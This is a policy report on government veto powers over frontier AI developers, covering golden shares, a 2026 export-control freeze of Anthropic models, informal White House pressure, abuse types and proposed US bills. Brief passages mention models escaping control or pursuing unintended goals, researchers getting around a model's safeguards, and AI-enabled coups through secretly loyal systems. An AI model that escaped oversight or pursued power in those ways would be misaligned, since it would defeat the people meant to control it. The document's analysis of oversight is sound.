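# Procedural safeguards against political abuse of state veto rights over AI developers

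## State vetoes over AI developers and the ways they can be abused

A state veto right is a government's legal power to block a decision that a company would otherwise be free to make. Governments have long held this power over arms makers, utilities and other firms they consider strategic. In 2026 the idea reached frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, after those models became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to alarm security officials. A government with a veto can stop a dangerous release, but it can also hold up a harmless one because the company has criticised it, or let a dangerous one through because the company is friendly.

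Political abuse of a veto means using, threatening or withholding it for partisan or personal ends instead of its proper purpose. People disagree about whether procedural safeguards can prevent this, such as a second signature, published grounds, a deadline or a quick court hearing.

A government can hold a veto through a share, a contract or a statute. A golden share gives its holder consent rights out of proportion to its economic value. The company's charter lists decisions that the company cannot lawfully take without the holder's consent. In a contract, the company promises the government not to do certain things without permission, usually in return for something such as approval of a merger. The contract need not be public. A statute does not require the company's agreement. It gives an official the power to forbid a class of transactions or to require a licence for them, and every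 company it covers must comply.

Any of these vetoes can be drafted either to require approval or to let the company proceed unless an official objects. If approval is required, an official can stop the company by leaving its request unanswered. If the company may proceed by default, the official has to act to stop it, which usually produces a document.

A state veto could cover at least five of an AI developer's decisions: releasing a new model, selling control of the company, moving its headquarters or legal home abroad, transferring model weights, and choosing customers, including who gets a powerful model first and who never gets it. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that, with its architecture, make up the whole working system. A veto over releases or customers gives an official far more leverage than a veto over the sale of the company, because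 it creates many more occasions to ask for something in return. A company sells control of itself once, if ever, but it releases models several times a year, with rivals close behind, and takes on customers all the time.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The most concrete American example comes from steelmaking. In June 2025, Japan's Nippon Steel completed its $14.1 billion purchase of U.S. Steel, which had been fought over in the 2024 presidential campaign (The Japan Times, 2025). President Donald Trump approved the deal after Nippon Steel made concessions, including a golden share.

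According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the government can use the share to block cuts in the promised capital investment, a change of the company's name or headquarters, a move of its legal home out of the US, a transfer of production or jobs abroad, material acquisitions of competing American businesses, and certain decisions on closing or idling plants and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing. Newsio (2025) reports that protections for the Granite City Works in Illinois end in 2027 and those for employees' base salaries end in 2030, and puts the promised investment at $10.8 billion. The share pays no dividend, carries no ordinary votes and cannot be transferred. The government can also appoint one independent director, according to S&P Global.

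The rights over U.S. Steel's headquarters and legal home would apply to an AI developer almost unchanged. But none of the listed rights cover the company's products, so U.S. Steel can introduce a new grade of steel without government consent. A veto over model releases, by contrast, would involve the government directly in a developer's main business.

Under the charter, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president, and the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House said the share belongs to whoever is president, but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump. On either reading, one signature is enough while Trump holds office. David McCall, president of the United Steelworkers union, complained in Newsio's report of "a startling degree of personal power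 over a corporation". Five months after the deal closed, Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, claimed the share as "I, President Donald J. Trump" and designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise its powers. The charter is public, but the law firm Weil notes that the national security agreement behind it is not.

The first reported use of the golden share came within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November. CBT News reported that nearly 800 jobs depended on the plant, though the company said it would keep paying wages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called chief executive David Burritt, and on Friday, September 19 the company dropped the plan, saying it was pleased to have found a solution. The Japan Times, citing The Wall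 Street Journal, reported that Lutnick told Burritt Trump was invoking the share. The White House, in a statement carried by Transport Topics, said it had blocked the closure "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The difference matters because invoking the share would have produced a refusal of consent with a date and a name on it, whereas a threat could change the company's plan without one.

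This was not necessarily abuse. The union said the closure plan broke a takeover condition that required the plant to keep running until 2027. If so, the government was enforcing an agreement the buyers had signed. But because U.S. Steel backed down, nobody had to decide whether ending slab processing counted as idling a plant, and no official had to give reasons.

### What governments hold over AI developers in December 2026

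No government is publicly known to hold a golden share in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or France's Mistral. Governments have a little more power through contracts, such as the agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. The strongest powers are statutory, and the United States used one in June 2026, days after saying it did not intend to.

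As late as May, when the big developers agreed to let the government test their models, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says this access could last up to 30 days before a launch. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12 the Commerce Department put both under export control.

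The department used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. In this case, the requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the export order worked as a veto on domestic release too.

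It is doubtful that Commerce had this power. A person who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. It also cites a pending bill that would grant the authority the department assumed it already had. The department could reply that access amounts to transfer, because foreign rivals copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can take that apart too. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities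 gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for extending that worry to all foreigners everywhere.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The government has used this power once, on a contested legal basis, and has not renounced it.

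An informal practice developed alongside it. In late June, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally in July, after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied this, telling Quartz (2026) that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

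The denial is probably legally correct. In practice, a company that has just watched its closest rival lose two models in an afternoon will feel pressure to comply with a request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a think tank opposed to the administration, argues that the June letter is a standing threat to every developer and that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The government finished the detailed framework for the scheme in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 did not add a veto. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in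 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

Several American proposals would give the government shares in AI companies, and people often confuse these with golden shares. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the term for any partial equity stake. A golden share earns nothing but lets its holder block the decisions listed in the company's charter. Altman reportedly floated the idea that leading developers give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). An ordinary holding of that size would earn money but could be outvoted, so it would not give the government a veto by itself. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company, from chipmakers to AI developers,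 according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). A holder of half the votes can stop nearly anything that needs a majority. Neither plan had become law by early November, and Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake as of July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

According to Fortune (2025), the US government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel through an $8.9 billion deal, and Britain, Brazil and China have long used arrangements like golden shares to keep influence over private firms.

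In China the usual arrangement is for a state-backed investor to buy about 1% of a technology company's operating subsidiary, together with a board seat. ByteDance, which develops the Doubao models, has had such a shareholder since 2021, with the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote that director unless the company's articles provide otherwise, so the stake seems to give the state information and a say in decisions rather than a veto. The state has firmer power through regulation. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion. Regulators can therefore block a release by delaying the registration, without ever formally refusing it.

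Britain and France have statutory vetoes over ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can block or unwind acquisitions, and buyers in certain sectors, including AI, must notify the government first. Britain also keeps golden shares in the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. Its AI Security Institute tests new models by agreement with the developers. In France, foreign investors need the economy minister's approval to take control of a company in a sensitive field, including AI. The EU largely controls the release of models there. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine providers that refuse.

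### Four kinds of abuse

The abuse most people picture is an unjustified veto. An official blocks a release, a sale or a customer for a bad reason and states a respectable one, which lawyers call a pretext. This leaves a formal decision that the company has a strong motive to challenge, but the document may not help much. The June 12 letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics about the security concern.

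The facts behind that letter are still in dispute, and a reviewer could not settle them from the letter alone. The government acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had a clear interest in that result. An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked for a pause and the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, called the launch reckless. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate, though it cites the administration's dispute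 with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk as a reason for suspicion.

When an official only threatens a veto, there is no formal decision for a court to set aside. The official says what might happen, the company changes course, and the record shows a business choice. Granite City fits this description, whatever one thinks of the merits. So does the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI announced as its own step at the government's request. A company that has avoided a conflict by complying also has little wish to complain.

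Consent given in return for a favour is harder to detect, because the official record contains only a formal approval. The favour itself might be a donation, a contract for a friend or a change in how the model answers questions about a politician, and both parties gain by keeping it secret. A competitor might object if it found out.

It can also be hard to tell a favour from a proper condition. To get its models back, Anthropic promised earlier government access, faster sharing of information about misuse, staff for joint research and a significant allocation of computing power. All of these relate to security, the stated purpose of the controls, but some are also valuable to the government in their own right. Nvidia and AMD, whose advanced chips need export licences for China, agreed to pay the administration 15% of their revenue from chips sold there. That money goes to the government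 rather than to a politician, but it is difficult to see how sharing revenue makes a chip less dangerous. A workable test is whether the condition serves the purpose of the veto, but outsiders can apply it only if the conditions are public.

The last abuse is a refusal to veto an ally. An official allows a release that the rules would justify stopping, because the developer is a supporter or because the official's family owns part of the company. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which he has invested. It also imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" with access to the newest models before an election. Nobody has shown that either case has happened, but both would be hard to rule out because the framework is unpublished.

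How visible this favouritism is depends on whether the law lets officials object to a release or requires their consent first. If a company may go ahead unless an official objects, sparing an ally takes no action and leaves no record, while blocking a critic requires an order. If every release needs consent, an official must sign the ally's approval but can hold up a critic by leaving the application unanswered. A legislature that wants to expose both the favours and the obstruction would have to require a written answer to every request by a fixed date, with reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

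### Why threats work

Threats deserve the most attention of the four, since they are cheap to make and leave so little behind. A simple model shows what makes them effective. Suppose an official demands a concession and hints at a veto if the company refuses. Let p be the chance that the official carries out the threat, L the company's loss for each week of delay, and T the number of weeks until relief arrives, whether from a court, an expiry date or a change of mind. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × L × T. A company that cares only about money will give up anything that costs it less than this, so the ceiling on the concession is

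C = p × L × T

If p = 0.5 and L = $40 million, figures chosen only for illustration, each week of expected delay adds $20 million to the most the official can extract. That ceiling is $600 million if relief takes 30 weeks and $80 million if it takes 4. The official has this leverage even if the company would eventually win in court, as long as winning takes a long time.

The same arithmetic applies to a veto already in force, with p equal to 1. A company facing another 30 weeks would pay up to $1.2 billion to have the veto lifted. The Anthropic freeze lasted 18 days, or about 2.6 weeks, which would have meant a loss of roughly $103 million at $40 million a week. But that freeze ended by agreement. A company that refused to make any commitments and waited for a judge might have faced a much larger T, and would have had to use that T in its calculation.

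Procedural safeguards can reduce each term. Faster review shortens T. Requiring several people to agree should lower p, at least if they are independent of one another. A narrower veto, which stops one feature or one group of customers instead of a whole launch, reduces L.

The model makes several simplifications. It assumes that every week of delay causes the same loss, but a frontier AI model loses much of its value once a competitor ships a better one, so losses may climb steeply and then flatten. It treats p as fixed, although carrying out one threat makes the next more believable to every other developer. It has a single round, whereas a company that gives in once may expect another demand, and so might sensibly refuse even when giving in would lose it less in that round. It also omits other levers governments have, such as public contracts, which quick relief from a veto does not address.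 Finally, the formula also applies to justified threats, such as one against a company with a truly dangerous AI model, where the public would want the pressure.

The most troubling omission is the harm a concession does to everyone else. C measures only the cost to the company, which may be very small by comparison. Giving one party's campaign staff early access, or softening an answer about a minister, might cost a developer a few thousand dollars and cause it some embarrassment. Cutting T from 30 weeks to 4 lowers the ceiling from $600 million to $80 million, but the cost of such favours is well below both figures.

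## The case for leaving the veto to the government's discretion

Every procedural safeguard takes time, spreads information or gives someone else the power to refuse. People who would leave a veto mostly to the government's discretion think these drawbacks are too serious when the decision concerns a dangerous AI model. Hardly anyone argues in public for a veto with no limits. The case for discretion is scattered across officials' defenses of the June order against Anthropic, commentary on the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, and two old Supreme Court decisions.

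### Speed, secrecy and unforeseen threats

The Commerce Department's June order came three days after the launch of Fable 5, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global reported. A defender of discretion would add that even a two-week review would have left the model open to hostile users, who would have kept whatever they learned from it after a ban.

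Waiting to suspend a dangerous model can harm the public more than it saves the company. Consider again a developer that loses $40 million for each week of delay, or about $5.7 million a day. Suppose its model could cause $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill that would allow emergency orders against AI models. A day's suspension is then worth its cost to the company if the chance of that damage on that day is above roughly 0.6%. An official could therefore be right to stop a model that is 99% likely to do no harm that day, but a rule requiring proof that harm is more likely than not would forbid it. However, nobody can refute a claimed risk of 1%, so an official could easily use such a claim as a pretext.

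Secrecy matters because the evidence for a veto may come from an intercepted message or an informant in a foreign government. If officials must publish their grounds, or show them to the company's lawyers, they may have to choose between protecting the source and using the veto.

Published criteria are also limited to the dangers legislators have thought of. The FRONTIER Act covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in certain ways, such as helping to make a weapon, committing a crime without human oversight or escaping control. A model that helped human fraudsters take a few thousand dollars each from a million people would probably fall outside the definition, since people direct the thefts and no single theft comes near the threshold. An official with open-ended power could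 stop that model, but could also stop a model because its developer had annoyed the president and justify the decision on other grounds.

### Elected governments and unelected companies

The argument from accountability became prominent in February and March 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for purposes including mass surveillance. A Washington Times opinion piece (2026) asked why a software engineer in San Francisco should have more say over a mission than generals or members of Congress. Thayer (2026) wrote in *In Claude We Trust?*, published by the America First Policy Institute, that no company "should be able to dictate the terms of war". OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had just signed a defence contract, called for a debate on whether elected governments or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI, according to The Strategist's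 *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*.

The argument is stronger against giving the decision to trustees or judges. On this view, the person who will be blamed for the decision should make it. A minister can lose office for letting a disastrous model onto the market, but a judge with life tenure cannot lose office for ordering the government to let it back on.

But most of these writers were comparing governments with companies, which leaves open how much discretion an official should have within the government. Thayer gives the job to the federal government "including Congress", and the Washington Times piece also appeals to elected representatives. If Congress counts, a statute that limits the president's veto is as democratic as the veto itself. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, treats the executive, the companies and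 Congress as separate candidates for setting the rules. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, trust neither party to the dispute and want to repair democratic institutions instead. The accountability argument is a good answer to a company that wants to ignore a lawful veto, but it doesn't give the president priority over Congress.

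### *Waterman* and *Egan*

The best-known legal version of this argument comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chicago & Southern Air Lines, Inc. v. Waterman Steamship Corp.* (1948). Two American companies wanted air routes between the U.S. mainland and the Caribbean. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, chose Chicago and Southern over Waterman. By law, the Board had to send its draft order to the president before publishing it, and the president could change anything in it. The president required changes, citing only "certain factors relating to our broad national welfare" and other matters of presidential responsibility.

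Waterman sued. The statute let courts review any Board order except those about foreign airlines. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for five justices, conceded that a literal reading allowed the suit, but the majority still threw it out. Jackson reasoned that there is no final decision to review before the president approves an order, and that afterwards the decision belongs to the president. He added that it may rest on intelligence reports that judges should not see, even in private. Foreign policy decisions involve "large elements of prophecy", he wrote, and only officials "directly responsible to the people whose welfare they advance or imperil" should make them.

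Justice William Douglas, dissenting with three others, accepted that courts should not review the president's own choices. But the president's changes had not affected the applications in this case, so the Board alone had picked the winner. Waterman complained that the Board lacked substantial evidence that the winning airline was fit to run the route, but no court would hear that complaint because the president had approved the order. An AI developer that lost an approval to a competitor could be in the same position under Jackson's rule. However, Jackson was interpreting a statute that gave the president control over every detail of the Board's decisions, a degree of control the opinion called unparalleled in American administration. A president without such a statute would have a much weaker claim that courts should not review an AI veto.

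In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because he had convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, and had not disclosed two earlier firearms convictions. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the Board could review whether the Navy had followed the required steps and whether it could have moved Egan to a less sensitive post, but not whether the refusal was justified.

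Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, described a clearance as a prediction about how someone will behave, and thought it "not reasonably possible for an outside nonexpert body" to review the substance of that prediction. He also saw a conflict between two standards of proof. Officials grant a clearance only if it is clearly consistent with national security, so doubt counts against the applicant. The Board would have made the Navy prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, so doubt would have counted in Egan's favour. The same difficulty arises with the model that is 99% safe.

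Some of this reasoning carries over to AI. Judges also have no special skill at predicting whether a model will help someone attack a power grid. But a clearance gives access to the government's secrets, and Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to one, whereas an AI model belongs to its developer. It is also less clear who the experts are. The developer's engineers usually know the model best, and Commerce acted in June on Amazon's report, while the government knows more about what foreign adversaries are planning. Egan also received the Navy's reasons, a chance to inspect the evidence, a written decision and an internal appeal, whereas Anthropic received a letter that, by its account, did not specify the security concern.

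Presidents' lawyers have read more into *Egan* than the Court decided. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argued that the case was originally about what Congress meant in a civil service statute, and that the Court strayed from that question when it discussed the president's constitutional powers. The study covered more than 180 judicial decisions (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). Blackmun wrote for the Court that judges hold back in security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore order a review of AI vetoes without overturning *Egan*, although a president might well claim a constitutional power to resist it. Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought Congress had already provided a procedure that protected secrets and still gave employees a hearing.

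### How developers can exploit the safeguards

A rich developer can use a safeguard to keep a dangerous model on the market. A bill that Anthropic drafted is a recent example. In June the company asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, as Quartz reported. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the company was circulating a confidential draft under which the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision overriding state laws, but not the court requirement.

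Anthropic's draft sets about the same danger threshold as the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion or 50 people. The two bills differ mainly in what happens during a legal challenge. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect when the company receives it, and filing a lawsuit does not suspend it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay available until a judge ruled, so every delay would help the developer. In fairness, Anthropic had just lost two models to a legally doubtful letter, and any company in that position would want a judge involved first.

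If an order needs two signatures, a developer can block it by winning over one of the signatories, perhaps with the prospect of a well-paid job. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring the commerce secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but not to get that official's agreement.

Deadlines also give a developer a chance to outlast an order. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45 days, and the secretary cannot repeat it on the same facts. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If each takes the full time, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order with written findings. A company with a large legal team could submit more technical evidence than the hearing officer could review in time. If the secretary missed the deadline, the developer could put the model back on sale even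 if it was dangerous.

### Whether voters can punish secret decisions

The accountability argument depends on voters finding out what officials did. The June letter was confidential, and the public learned of it from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and from Anthropic, which had to tell its customers why the models had stopped working. If a developer gave in to a threat, voters would hear even less about it.

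Even when voters know about a veto, they rarely get to vote on it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes an assessment that the November midterms showed voters were "unhappy about AI", and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. That response to AI in general does not show whether voters approved of the June order. The election also leaves President Trump in office, and the Constitution bars him from running again. Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, was appointed commerce secretary, not elected.

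The abuse can also be public. In 2018 Trump announced that he had revoked the security clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director and an outspoken critic. Commentators thought the president's nearly unchecked authority over clearances allowed even such plain retaliation. Trump lost the next election and won the one after it, and it is hard to read either result as voters' judgment on the revocation.

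Congressional questioning has done a little better. When members of the House asked about the order at a budget hearing, Kessler disclosed that there had been no interagency review, but Commerce had already lifted the controls.

### An interim order followed by full review

Even when an emergency is a good reason to act before a review, a review should still follow. The FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan listed as pending in a House committee in September, would allow the commerce secretary to stop a model on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if the danger is too close. The company could then demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days, though the secretary could renew it any number of times on fresh findings. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington,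 which would have to set a timetable within 10 days.

The June episode suggests that 45 days is long enough for the first stage. Commerce kept its controls on Anthropic's models for 18 days. With this power, it could have acted just as quickly and held the models back for longer. But it might have lacked a sufficient reason, because a way around a model's safeguards does not necessarily create an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Letting the government act faster would not settle how serious a danger must be to justify using the power.

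The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give officials more freedom once something has gone wrong. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which includes a model pursuing almost any unintended goal outside testing. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and a request unanswered after five days would count as refused. It could also challenge the order in an appeals court, but the order would have no expiry date. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill, wants the government to have "clear authority and process", according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from his office. The bill would not help officials stop a dangerous launch in advance, because they could act only after an incident.

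An interim order still gives an official considerable leverage. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, unless the challenger claimed that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. A company that believed the order was punishment for criticizing the president would apparently have to wait for the final order. At $40 million a week, 45 days would cost the company about $257 million, so an official whose threat had an even chance of being carried out could extract a concession worth up to $129 million.

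The compromise also addresses concerns about speed better than concerns about secrecy. The bill would require the secretary to give the developer all the information behind the order at the hearing, with no exception for classified material. An official whose evidence came from a vulnerable source would have to leave that evidence out or risk exposing the source. Congress could let security-cleared lawyers see the classified material on the company's behalf, though intelligence agencies might resist even that.

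The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gives a different reason might therefore be able to avoid the procedure. According to the Miami Herald, the June letter relied on a 2018 law about controlling emerging technologies essential to national security, and a future secretary could try to use the same law.

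## The case for a veto limited by procedure

Many people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous AI model do not trust any one official with that power. They would let officials block a release as long as none of them could do it alone, in secret, indefinitely or without answering to a court. Several American proposals take versions of this position but differ on which of those conditions matter.

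### Binding the government in advance

Congress can agree on limits much more easily before a dispute arises than during one, when everyone knows whom a limit would help. Beforehand, members do not know who will next use the veto or which developer will be out of favour. Republicans who want their own president to use the veto freely have to consider that a Democrat could inherit the same power. A developer on good terms with this White House may also lose favour under the next.

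A rough calculation shows when a party should accept limits. Suppose it expects to hold the presidency for a share q of the years the law will last. It gains G from each year in which its own president can use the veto freely, and loses H from each year in which an opponent can. Limits on everyone leave the party better off if

(1 − q) × H > q × G

A party that expects to govern half the time should accept limits on the veto if its opponents' abuse would hurt it more than its own freedom to use the veto would help. But the Republicans have two more years in the White House. If they look ten years ahead and expect even odds after those two years, they expect to govern 60% of the time, so the harm from their opponents' abuse has to be more than 1.5 times the benefit of their own freedom. Limits would also slow action against real dangers, which would hurt both parties, so the harm from abuse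 has to be greater still.

President Trump, who cannot run again, has even less reason to agree, since for him personally q is close to 1. Congress could delay the limits until January 2029, because nobody yet knows who will be president then. The Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election. But delaying the limits would leave officials free of them for two years in which AI is likely to advance a great deal.

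Limits might also make the veto work better by making companies more willing to share reports like Amazon's. A company has a reason to withhold a report if it expects officials to use it against firms they dislike. Fixed grounds for a veto and equal treatment of firms would weaken that reason. This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it yet.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could seize power if it had exclusive access to AI systems far better than people at planning, persuasion and cyberattack. They recommend sharing the most capable systems among several stakeholders, and they want governments to oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A veto over customers could create exclusive access if an official refused a model to everyone except the president's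 staff. But Davidson et al. also worry about company leaders who build systems secretly loyal to themselves, which is a reason for some public check on developers.

### Proposals written for AI

The most detailed plan for limiting an AI veto comes from a company that would be subject to the veto. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed giving a federal agency a way to stop a developer from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, to restrict models already in use. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier would not let the evaluator block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

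Under one of the options in Anthropic's plan, the agency could not act on its own opinion of a model's danger. It would need to show one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required safety documents or outside evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

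Legislators could also require the agency to sue for any remedy. In an imminent emergency, the agency might impose a provisional remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a remedy through expedited judicial review. Anthropic presented all these safeguards as options for legislators to choose from.

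The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would limit the veto more tightly than the framework, although a spokesperson told reporters that it represented the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The framework would cover a "foreseeable and material" risk, while the draft requires a "foreseeable, imminent" one, as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported. The framework also lists automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse, which the draft omits from its grounds for blocking a model. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but that period would begin only when they finished their assessment, according to Tech Times UK.

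The draft also sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, whom the developers could pay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Stanciuc that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's own framework had warned of this "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

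Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, went further in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), writing that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is a fair complaint about the draft's narrow grounds for a veto, but the comparison depends on what the government can lawfully do today. The government's only recent veto relied on an export rule that may not have covered the models, so some of the power that the draft would remove may never have existed.

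The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, gives officials more discretion, because they could stop a model first and defend the order afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act goes further. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the act covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary would issue the shutdown orders, so one department would both define an emergency and declare it. A developer that defied an order could owe $20 million a day.

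An older bill has the fewest procedural limits. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. It would forbid anyone to release a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing program and gave the secretary any material needed for it, including code, training data and weights. The secretary would have no formal veto, since a model would not have to pass the tests. But a company could not lawfully release its model until it had answered the latest request, and the bill limits neither the number of requests nor the length of testing. It also doesn't specify grounds for refusal, require notice or a hearing, or provide for court review. A company could still sue under general administrative law, but it would have few specific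 rules to rely on.

The same bill does contain two real limits. The secretary could not change the definition of a covered system without a joint resolution of Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. However, the ban on releases by anyone outside the program has no end date, so the bill, read literally, would forbid every covered release once the program expired. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a better sunset clause would end the ban as well.

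The bill's penalty also looks too small. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, so a developer losing $5.7 million a day from a delayed launch would save money by releasing its model and paying the minimum. But the bill sets no maximum, so the threat of a larger fine might be enough to deter the developer.

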